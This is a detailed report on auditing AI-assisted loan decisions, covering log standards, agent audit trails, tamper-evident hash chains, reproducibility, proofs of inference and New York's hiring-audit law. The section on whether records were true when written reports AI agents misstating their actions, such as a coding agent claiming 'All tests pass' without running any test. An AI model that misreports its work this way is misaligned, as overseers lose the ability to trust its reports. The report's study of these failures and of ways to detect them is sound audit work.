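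CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) contains the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025. A log entry can include a timestamp, its source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. The draft groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- operation, including software errors, unusual inputs, and user requests and their outcomes;
- automated monitoring, including signs of attack, unwanted bias, or drift (a gradual change in the model's performance);
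- human oversight.

The provider decides which events are relevant based on risk and must justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also state what happens if the log runs out of memory. The lender's auditor could ask for this document and check whether each event the provider considers relevant appears in the logs. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so the auditor should also check when the provider last revised its criteria.

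According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, much of the required information concerns errors, including codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and escalation. The refusal of 3 November involved no software error because the system applied an outdated clause, so a log designed around errors could contain little about it.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. This definition is useful to an auditor because a missing guardrail check can count as an event. The draft groups events by purpose, and the table adds a possible example for each.

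| Purpose | Possible event at the lender |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations | The search returns a withdrawn clause |
| Finding possible substantial modifications | The provider replaces the language model |
| Monitoring by the provider after sale | The refusal rate for self-employed applicants rises sharply |
| Monitoring by the deployer | An officer overrules a recommendation |

The same draft defines "traceability" under Article 12 to mean that the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires less than reconstructing a refusal would. The lender's system may well have met both conditions on 3 November, so logs without the retrieved clause could satisfy this definition without resolving the applicant's complaint.

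Neither standard appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The ISO text reached its final draft in spring. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed both as under development in July. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still listed the ISO text as a project in mid-November, although the text's title already includes the year 2026.

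The European draft opened for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the logging duties start. The standard could come sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leaves comments for the next version. It is unclear whether the logging standard will take this route. EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, is further ahead. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October.

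Until the logging standards are final, the lender's auditor can use ideas from the drafts but should report a departure from a draft as a breach only if the provider promised in a contract to follow that draft.

### Agents that take many steps

The lender's system follows the same steps for every application. If the provider replaced it with an agent that chooses its own steps, the agent might order a second credit report, search a register of employers, and pass the income check to another agent. The eight records would still show how the case began and ended, but not what happened in between. The table lists what else the trail would need.

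| Added record | What it contains | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool, the values sent, the result and any outside effect | The agent ordered a report on someone with the same name |
| Permission | Which agent acted, for whom, within what limits and until when | The agent opened a spouse's bank statements without authority |
| Refused action | The attempted action and the rule that stopped it | The agent repeatedly tried to send a letter without a signature |
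| Hand-off | The sender, the recipient and the exact content passed on | A summary left out the fact that the applicant had repaid a loan |

Each agent needs its own identity, because if agents work through a loan officer's account, the trail will attribute their actions to the officer. Some systems create agents for a single task and delete them seconds later, so the record of an agent's identity and permissions has to be kept after the agent is deleted. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its web requests, which lets a website verify where they came from. The website's own log can then serve as independent evidence.

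Timestamps may not be enough to put agents' steps in order. If two computers' clocks differ by half a second and their agents exchange messages in a tenth of a second, a reply can appear to come before its request. Each record should therefore include the identifier of the step that triggered it. When several companies' agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is best placed to keep these identifiers consistent.

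Google recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters and outputs, and its intermediate reasoning where feasible. More detailed logs are more attractive to attackers because they can contain personal data and sensitive tool settings. At 60 steps per application, the lender would collect 2.4 million records a quarter. Nobody will read them all, so the auditor needs software that can find missing approvals, unusual tool calls and broken chains of hand-offs.

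### How people used the output

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that even a complete system log can be inadequate. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Current logs mostly contain system events, such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors.
2. Many serious failures arise between people and the system, for example when nobody knows who is responsible or when oversight exists only on paper.
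3. System logs do not capture these failures.
4. For high-risk systems that people work with, such logs are therefore not enough to comply with Article 12.

The paper proposes recording transfers of authority, the system's declared and observed roles, oversight checkpoints, attempts to repair misunderstandings, signs of what an answer is based on, and who was responsible for the final decision.

Suppose two officers at a lender each agree with 98% of the system's recommendations. One reads every credit file for four minutes, while the other signs off on a decision every 20 seconds. A log of recommendations and final decisions would look the same for both, but a record of which files they opened, and for how long, would show the difference. Since the SCHUFA judgment, how carefully an officer reviews the files could also matter legally.

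Interaction records are still indirect evidence, because an officer who knows that the software measures reading time can leave a file open without reading it. The test with reversed recommendations gives stronger evidence.

One of the paper's two illustrations is an invented hiring process. The other, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, is weaker support than it first appears. The airline's chatbot told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, although a page on the airline's website ruled this out. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The customer had a screenshot of the chat, and comparing it with the web page was enough to expose the mistake. An ordinary log of outputs would have worked as well as the screenshot. Interaction records might also have shown whether the customer opened the page the chatbot linked to.

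The legal conclusion is also open to dispute. Article 12 explicitly requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, and CEN's definition of traceability concerns how the system functioned. But deployers need logs that help them monitor the system's operation, and it is hard to monitor a recommendation system without knowing what people do with its recommendations. The ISO draft would close part of the gap because it lists human oversight as a trigger and gives a user override as an example of an event.

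The lender could sensibly record opening times, edits, overrides and the officer's own reason for each refusal. Recording every mouse movement would add little evidence and amount to close surveillance of staff. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs to legitimise such surveillance.

### Records split between organisations

The lender has to answer the applicant's complaint, but the provider runs the model. The lender can record the request it sent and the reply it received, but the model build, the provider's own instructions and any changes to its filters are on the provider's systems. If the provider builds on another company's model, that company has further records. "Version 3.1" in the lender's trail may be just a product name, and the provider could have changed the model behind it twice since October.

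The provider may refuse to hand over its logs because they contain trade secrets or other customers' data. Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers, which let an auditor connect two organisations' records without copying everything:

1. The provider stores its own record of the lender's request and calculates a hash of it.
2. It sends the lender a signed reference that contains the record's location and identifiers, the hash, and a few harmless details such as the model build.
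3. The lender stores this reference with the application number.
4. If the applicant complains, the auditor asks the provider for the record, recalculates the hash and compares the two.

Matching hashes show that the provider has produced the record it signed on the day and has not substituted a more convenient one.

A signature does not make a record true, because a provider that logs the wrong model build will sign that incorrect record. The pointer proves that a record existed but cannot restore it if the provider deletes it. The lender's contract should therefore require the provider to keep its records for as long as the lender keeps its own and let the lender's auditor inspect them. Another option in the paper is a shared ledger run by a neutral party. The demonstration software writes to a single log file, so it does not test either arrangement between organisations.

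### Retention against privacy

A complete trail of 40,000 applications also contains many people's financial details. The guardrail's records are especially sensitive because the filter picks out the drafts that mention an applicant's health or ethnicity.

The lender has reasons to keep the records for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. If that minimum already applied, the lender would have to keep records of the refusal of 3 November 2026 only until May 2027. Under Germany's ordinary limitation period, the applicant could bring a claim they learned of in 2026 until the end of 2029. Discrimination may become visible only after someone compares a year or more of decisions.

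Under CEN's draft, how long logs must be kept depends on the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, they must be kept until someone can identify it and trace its source. A lender can usually correct a wrongly refused loan by making a new decision, but not if the applicant has lost a house because of the delay.

The GDPR, by contrast, lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and people can ask it to delete their data. The organisation can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims. These exceptions would cover many of the lender's records of refused applications, but they would not justify keeping every applicant's full file forever in case an auditor wants it.

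Some providers promise "zero data retention", meaning they do not store a customer's inputs and outputs after sending the reply. This reduces the risk of a leak, but the provider then has no copy from which to reconstruct the lender's decision. The lender can still use such a service if it saves the necessary logs in its own storage.

A court can also override a promise to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements.

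OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and a district judge rejected the objection in June. In October, the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged. The magistrate judge later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The lender should therefore tell applicants how long it normally keeps their data, but not promise that it will always delete the data on schedule.

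One technical way to ease the conflict is to put only hashes in the permanent trail and store the text separately, so that the lender can delete the text without altering the trail. As long as the text exists, the hash helps to prove that it is the original. Once the last copy is gone, nobody can recover the letter from its hash or rerun the application.

A plain hash may also fail to hide simple facts. If an applicant's monthly income is a whole number of euros below €10,000, a computer can hash all 10,000 possible values in a fraction of a second and find the match. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random value to the income before hashing it, and storing the random value elsewhere. Even then, the hash generally remains personal data while the lender can link it to the applicant.

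Redacting names, diagnoses and other details before storage protects applicants but can destroy evidence. If the lender replaces every diagnosis with "[removed]", the auditor cannot tell whether the filter held a draft because of a real illness or because of a surname on its word list. Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software records hashes and, optionally, a short preview of the text, which would be too little to reconstruct the refusal of 3 November unless the lender kept the full text elsewhere.

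Separate access lets the lender keep that text without showing it to everyone. An auditor might begin with times, versions and results, and open full files only for the sampled cases, with each access logged. VDE's summary of the ISO draft includes similar conditions for third parties, who must have permission, store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

The table shows how the lender could combine these measures. The periods are examples, and the lender would have to justify them under its national law.

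| Material | Access | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Times, versions, approvals and protected hashes | Auditors and system managers | Five years |
| Refusal letters and the data needed to rerun them | Complaints staff, and auditors for sampled cases | Until the period for claims ends |
| Drafts held for mentioning health or ethnicity | Senior officers and named auditors | Six months, or until any dispute ends |
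| Full files of approved applicants outside the loan account | Auditors, for sampled cases | Six months, then a random sample for three years |

The sample of approved applicants matters because an auditor cannot detect unequal treatment from refusals alone. If the lender deleted every approved file after six months, an auditor could later confirm that it had refused 300 applicants from a poor district for high repayments, but could not check whether it had approved people with the same repayments elsewhere.

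## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

The eight records of the refusal of 3 November help the auditor only if they are reliable, which depends on four separate properties:

- A record is **unaltered** if nobody has changed it since it was first written.
- A set of records is **complete** if every relevant event has a record.
- A record is **true when written** if it described the event correctly at the time.
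- A record is **sufficient to repeat the decision** if it contains everything needed to run the decision again.

A record can have any one of these properties and lack the other three, as the examples in the table do.

| The only property it has | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | A log that nobody has edited, but which omits 60 refusals, gives the wrong model version for the rest and contains no prompts |
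| Complete | A spreadsheet with a line for every refusal, in which staff entered the same default reason each time and later changed some dates; it contains no model settings |
| True when written | An officer's accurate notes on a few refusals, which a manager has since edited; they contain no model settings |
| Sufficient to repeat | All the settings and documents for one application, filed with a wrong signing time that someone later replaced with another wrong time; no other refusal has a file |

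### Hash chains

The hashes in an audit trail come from a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 256-bit code. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that produces it.

A hash stored next to its record gives little protection, because anyone who edits the record can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes this harder by calculating each record's hash from its content and the previous record's hash:

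*h*ᵢ = H(record *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

The demonstration software in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* works this way and begins the chain with the fixed value "GENESIS". The table shows a chain of three records, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System recommends refusal | GENESIS | 7c1e |
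| 2 | Officer signs after 25 seconds | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Letter sent | b94a | 20d7 |

Suppose a manager later changes the second record to "after 4 minutes". The auditor's program recalculates the hashes from the beginning. Record 1 still gives 7c1e, but record 2 now gives e35f instead of the stored b94a, so the program reports a mismatch at record 2. If the manager also replaces b94a with e35f, the mismatch moves to record 3, whose stored hash was calculated from b94a. The manager then has to recalculate record 3's hash as well, which gives 91c8.

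An operator who holds the whole chain, such as the lender, can alter a record and recalculate every hash that follows, because the method is public and a computer can recalculate a million hashes within seconds. The new chain is consistent, so the auditor's program finds nothing wrong. The lender could also cut off the last ten records, and the remaining chain would still pass. *Audit Trails* states that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but this is too strong if the lender holds the only copy.

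Depositing the latest hash with an outsider stops this. Suppose the lender sent 20d7 to a timestamping service on the evening of 3 November. The rewritten chain ends in 91c8, and the lender has no practical way to make a false version end in 20d7. The deposit protects all three records, and the service learns nothing about the applicant. It does not protect against earlier changes, so a lender that deposits a hash every midnight can still rewrite each day's records until midnight.

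The outsider has to be independent of the dispute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even a tamper-evident log requires trust in the operator if the operator also controls its storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, whose integrity checks require trust in Amazon's cloud business. That may be acceptable when an applicant complains about the lender, but not when the lender is in dispute with Amazon.

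Another method changes the secret key after every entry, so that an intruder who takes over the computer cannot forge earlier entries. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces it to work by Schneier and Kelsey in 1999. The method does not protect against a lender that kept the first key.

### Merkle trees

To check one early record in a chain, the auditor may have to recalculate hundreds of thousands of later hashes. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, called the root, remains. The lender deposits only the root with the outsider.

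With four records, the root is H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄)). To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the lender supplies the record and two hashes, *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). The auditor calculates *h*₃ from the record, combines it with *h*₄, combines the result with H(*h*₁, *h*₂), and checks that the final hash matches the deposited root.

Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that one record belongs among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The lender writes eight records for each of its 40,000 applications a quarter, or 320,000 records, so each proof needs 19 hashes. The lender can use a proof to show that an applicant's record was in the deposited tree without revealing anyone else's file.

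*Right to History* (2026) describes a working example, Certificate Transparency, in which public logs record the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. These logs provide consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of a log contains everything in an older version. Without these proofs, a lender could keep two versions of its log, deposit both roots, and later produce whichever version suited it.

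### Sequence numbers and independent records

A Merkle proof can show that a record is in the log, but not that nothing is missing. Sequence numbers help reveal deletions. If the log jumps from record 48212 to 48214, someone has removed a record or the software has lost one. But if the log assigns a number only when it writes a record, an event that never reaches the log leaves no gap. The lender should therefore number applications when they arrive.

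*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found such losses in ordinary use. The records of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the program rejected the reply but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The records looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the omissions only because they kept a second log outside the program.

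The lender needs a second source too. In a later quarter, the company that prints and posts its letters reports 12,000 refusal letters, but the lender's log contains only 11,940 refusals. The auditor first matches the two lists by application number, in both directions, because a net difference of 60 could hide 75 letters without a log entry and 15 logged refusals without a letter. Suppose every logged refusal has a letter, so that exactly 60 letters are unexplained. The auditor then takes these steps:

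1. Remove harmless differences, such as reprinted letters and letters for refusals logged at the end of the previous quarter. Suppose these account for 22 letters.
2. Look for the other 38 in records that the lender's log does not feed, such as the provider's copies of requests. Suppose the provider has 31 of them. The system handled these applications, but the lender's log lost the entries.
3. Find out who produced the remaining seven letters. If the provider's records are complete, someone refused these applicants without using the system.
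4. Read all 38 letters and reassess the decisions, because a missing record does not prove that a decision was wrong.
5. Report the lost entries and the bypass as separate findings, since they need different remedies.

The gap also affects sampling. If a random sample of 300 refusals from the log contains no faulty ones, there could still be up to about 119 among the 11,940 logged. The sample could not have included any of the 38 unlogged refusals, so unless the auditor has checked those separately, the upper limit rises to about 157. It is better to draw the sample from the posted letters.

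Some gaps in a record may remain unexplained. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would call the case "undecidable" and name the record that would settle it, which in this case is one that identifies the program that sent the email.

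Matching letters with the log still misses applicants who were refused without a letter or a log entry. The auditor can look for them by tracing each application received to a loan, withdrawal or refusal. This fails if the list of applications begins too late, as when a branch officer turns people away at the counter before entering their applications. The log starts when the system receives a form, so it omits these people even though its numbers have no gaps, its hash chain passes, and every refusal in it has a letter.

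Zhao proves that no test of such a log can establish completeness. Applied to the lender, the proof runs as follows:

1. Imagine two versions of the quarter. In one, nobody was turned away at the counter, and in the other, seven people were.
2. The lender's log is identical in both versions.
3. A test that reads only the log must therefore give the same answer for both.
4. "Every refusal is in the log" is true in the first version and false in the second, so a reliable test cannot answer yes.

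Signatures and deposited hashes do not help show that the log is complete, because they would be identical whether or not some decisions bypassed it. The auditor needs evidence from before the point where decisions could bypass the log, for example from test applicants sent to the branches. Disproving completeness is much easier, since one genuine refusal letter without a log entry is enough.

### Whether the records were true when written

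The model's account of its actions may be wrong, so it is a poor source for a log. The surrounding software carries out those actions, such as running a search or sending a letter, so it can record them directly.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) documents a coding agent that reported "All tests pass." Its session log contained twelve actions, all of them file reads or text searches through the test files, and none of them ran a test. The lender's model could similarly write that it had compared an application with clause 4.6 when the software had given it only clause 4.2.

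Such misreports are common enough to matter. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 679 user reports of agent failures, 10.3% of its sample, involved agents misstating their actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, which found that about 23% of episodes of misaligned behaviour were inaccurate self-reports. Both figures count only cases in which something had already gone wrong, so neither is an error rate per task.

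The surrounding software can also write false records, and a hash chain will preserve them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records of aider, another coding program, and made the program falsify them as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The records passed the hash-chain check in all 28 runs, while a comparison with a log kept outside the program exposed every falsehood. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

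In a harder test, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before producing any records. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading worked much less well on another set, where a majority of three human readers noticed 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones.

A provider's own copies can serve as the outside record. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. But these copies show only what passed between the software and the model. If the lender's software sends the model a wrong income, the provider's copy will contain the same error, so the auditor has to compare it with the credit agency's records.

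An approval needs an independent record too. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's log records that a user clicked "confirm", but the company's authorisation server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The lender could use a separate signing system to store the officer's approval with a hash of the exact letter. The hash would reveal any later change to the letter, but the record would not show whether the officer had understood the letter.

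### Why a repeated decision can differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice it often does not.

The cause is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The computer returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

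A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an applicant's result can depend on how many other people are using the service. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ.

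Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the researchers replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

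Making answers reproducible in this way slows generation. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, added the method to it. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed a reproducible answer could slow its whole batch, reducing throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text at normal speed, then checking it and redoing parts where necessary. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead of this approach is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need reproducible answers.

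The lender has to use such a mode for the original decision, because switching it on only for the audit makes the new runs match each other but not necessarily the original. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results also vary with the type and number of processors, though calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones largely removes the problem. The audit trail should therefore include the hardware, software versions, number format, temperature and any random seed. Even with these details, the lender can't rerun the decision if the provider has deleted the model.

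Suppose the log contains a refusal, and the auditor runs the application 20 times with the recorded settings. The table shows what the auditor can conclude.

| Result of the reruns | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 20 refusals | The result fits the record, but other settings might have produced it too |
| 19 refusals, one approval | The result fits the record, and the approval is probably ordinary variation |
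| 10 refusals, 10 approvals | The result fits the record, but the recommendation depended largely on chance, which is a finding in itself |
| 20 approvals | A refusal has at most a 14% chance per run at 95% confidence, so a setting may be missing or the record may be false |
| A single different output, although the original and the rerun both used a reproducible mode on the same hardware and software | The input, the model or a setting has changed, or the recorded output is wrong |

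Where the outputs differ also matters. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation is large for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1. A change in the letter's wording is therefore unremarkable. A changed recommendation is expected if the applicant is borderline, but suspicious if the model had given "refuse" a probability of 0.99.

### Proofs that do not reveal the model

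The lender's auditor cannot rerun a model that the provider keeps secret. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI decision, it works in three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them.
2. For a particular decision, the provider's computer produces a proof that the committed model turns this input into this output.
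3. The auditor's program checks the proof against the commitment, without access to the model.

Such proofs are already practical for small models. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested a credit-risk model with about 7,800 parameters. Producing a proof took 0.74 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds. Producing a proof takes roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model, which takes about seven millionths of a second, but producing proofs for an audit of 300 decisions would still take less than four minutes.

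Language models are far larger, but proofs for them improved quickly in 2026. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, as a baseline. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a prover that runs on one graphics processor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, and Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a separate system for models that run on ordinary production software. The times in the table are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and tasks.

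| System | Model and parameters | Proving time | Does the proof hide the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one test | Designed to, but part of the privacy proof is unfinished |

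Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If each application fits within that length, proofs for the lender's 12,000 refusals would cost about $770 and take about 308 hours on one processor. However, each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal its parameters, so the method suits models whose parameters are already public.

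FlashProve avoids that problem, but it takes 70 to 95 times the computing resources needed to run the model, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). By default it proves only one token of the output, which might be enough for a recommendation to "refuse" but not for a whole letter. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that it also does not check random sampling and that it accepts a reply someone has cut short as a complete, shorter one.

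A proof may also cover a slightly different model from the one the provider normally runs. Sable replaces the usual calculations with whole-number arithmetic, and for Qwen2.5 the most likely next token matches the original model's at only 86.3% of positions. The proof applies to real applicants' decisions only if the provider uses the whole-number version to make them. Song's design is meant to avoid this problem by proving the results of unmodified production software.

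An organisation could also commit to the approved model but run another in production, as Scaramuzza and colleagues warn. Requiring a proof for every real decision would rule this out. To require fewer proofs, the organisation could instead deposit a hash of every input and output and let the auditor choose afterwards which decisions need a proof.

Attested hardware offers another check on the running system. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a statement identifying the code it has loaded. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite tests in which older image-recognition models ran at most 2.13 times slower with this protection. The method takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could defeat the protection.

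Neither method checks whether the input was right. Both would confirm the refusal of 3 November, because the approved model correctly processed a clause that the lender had withdrawn.

### Does a tamper-evident log prove what happened?

Suppose the refused applicant complains in February that nobody reviewed the application. The lender replies that its tamper-evident log proves an officer did. This argument needs four premises:

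1. Nobody has changed the records since they were written.
2. Every event relevant to the question has a record.
3. Each record was true when written.
4. The records contain enough detail to answer the question.

The first premise holds if an outsider received the hash on the evening of 3 November and the lender made no changes earlier that day. The second is doubtful because the log covers only the screen on which the officer opened and signed the file. The officer may have read a printed copy beforehand, in which case the review took longer than 25 seconds. The third depends on whether the officer was at the computer, since a colleague may have used the officer's account. The fourth fails because the opening and signing times do not establish whether the officer considered the evidence.

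The lender could answer that nobody knew in November which refusals would lead to complaints, so nobody had a reason to falsify this record before depositing the hash. That is a good argument against the record having been tailored to the complaint, but it does not rule out honest mistakes or software that marks every file as "reviewed" by default.

The evidence still supports the narrower claim that the lender had recorded these statements by the evening of 3 November. This helps the applicant more than the lender. If the lender now says that the officer spent ten minutes viewing the file on screen, the applicant can cite the lender's own record of 25 seconds.

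## What audits have found and how far they can be relied on

An auditor could learn a good deal about the lender's system from the tests described so far. There is much less evidence on what happens when organisations have to undergo such checks or search their own records. The longest experience with a legal duty to audit AI decisions comes from hiring in New York City.

### New York City's hiring law

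New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the year before its use. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one.

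The audit is mostly a short calculation. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the auditor works out what share of each group it selects and compares the groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it, although other discrimination law still applies. The auditor calculates ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not for age or disability. The law does not require the auditor to check whether candidates receive true reasons or whether the employer keeps logs.

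Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters see a score alongside the candidate's CV can decide that its tool is exempt. If a similar law covered credit, a lender could claim the same exemption by pointing to the loan officer's signature.

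Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied the early results in *Null Compliance* by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These low figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and its website looks the same in all three cases. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The lender's auditor would face the same problem without an independent list of applications to compare the log with. For employers, a public register of the tools in use, including those they consider exempt, would provide an independent list to compare the published audits with.

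Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most tools treat the groups similarly, but employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that they did not have to publish. The eighteen employers that chose to publish are not a random sample, so their results are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how well the city enforced the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) covers the first two years, in which the responsible city department received only two complaints about these tools. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints route by calling the city's 311 information line, and 75% of their calls about the tools went to the wrong place. Candidates who haven't been told about a tool also have no reason to call, so two complaints are very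 weak evidence that employers were complying.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors then reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. Some of those may be lawful, because the auditors, like the department, were judging from outside. But the gap is large enough to show that the department's review was not a reliable measure of compliance.

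In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that sell the tools, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. None of the three studies measured whether the law made hiring fairer. Measuring that would require data on candidates from before and after the law took effect.

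### A trial of third-party assurance

The New York audits check one number and ignore how the employer chose, tested and monitored its tool. Kim and colleagues tried almost the opposite approach. Their framework covers a system's whole life, from the decision to build it to its monitoring in use, and an outside assessor applies it in four steps:

1. Find the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of affected communities.
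2. Interview them with a set list of questions, and collect the data, code, models and documents.
3. Grade each part of the work with a "maturity matrix", which describes four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
4. Combine the grades into one overall result and write a report with recommendations.

The matrix grades the process and the outcome separately. For "organisational feasibility", for example, a team is lagging on the process if it never considered how staff do the task today or how the system would fit into their work, and lagging on the outcome if the old way of working was better. A team can get credit for careful planning even if the system turns out badly.

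An assessment can have four overall results. The lowest is that the assessor had too little access to perform the evaluation. With adequate access, the assessor can find that the system fails to meet baseline expectations, meets only those, or also meets best practice. Counting inadequate access as a result is sensible because it stops a company from withholding its records and then presenting the lack of findings as a good sign.

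The researchers tried the framework on two systems, both at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. One tagged business documents at a private firm, and they interviewed four people who had worked on it. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people, including three end users. Each interview took one to two hours. The firm had already retired the tagging tool, and the agency was still testing its system.

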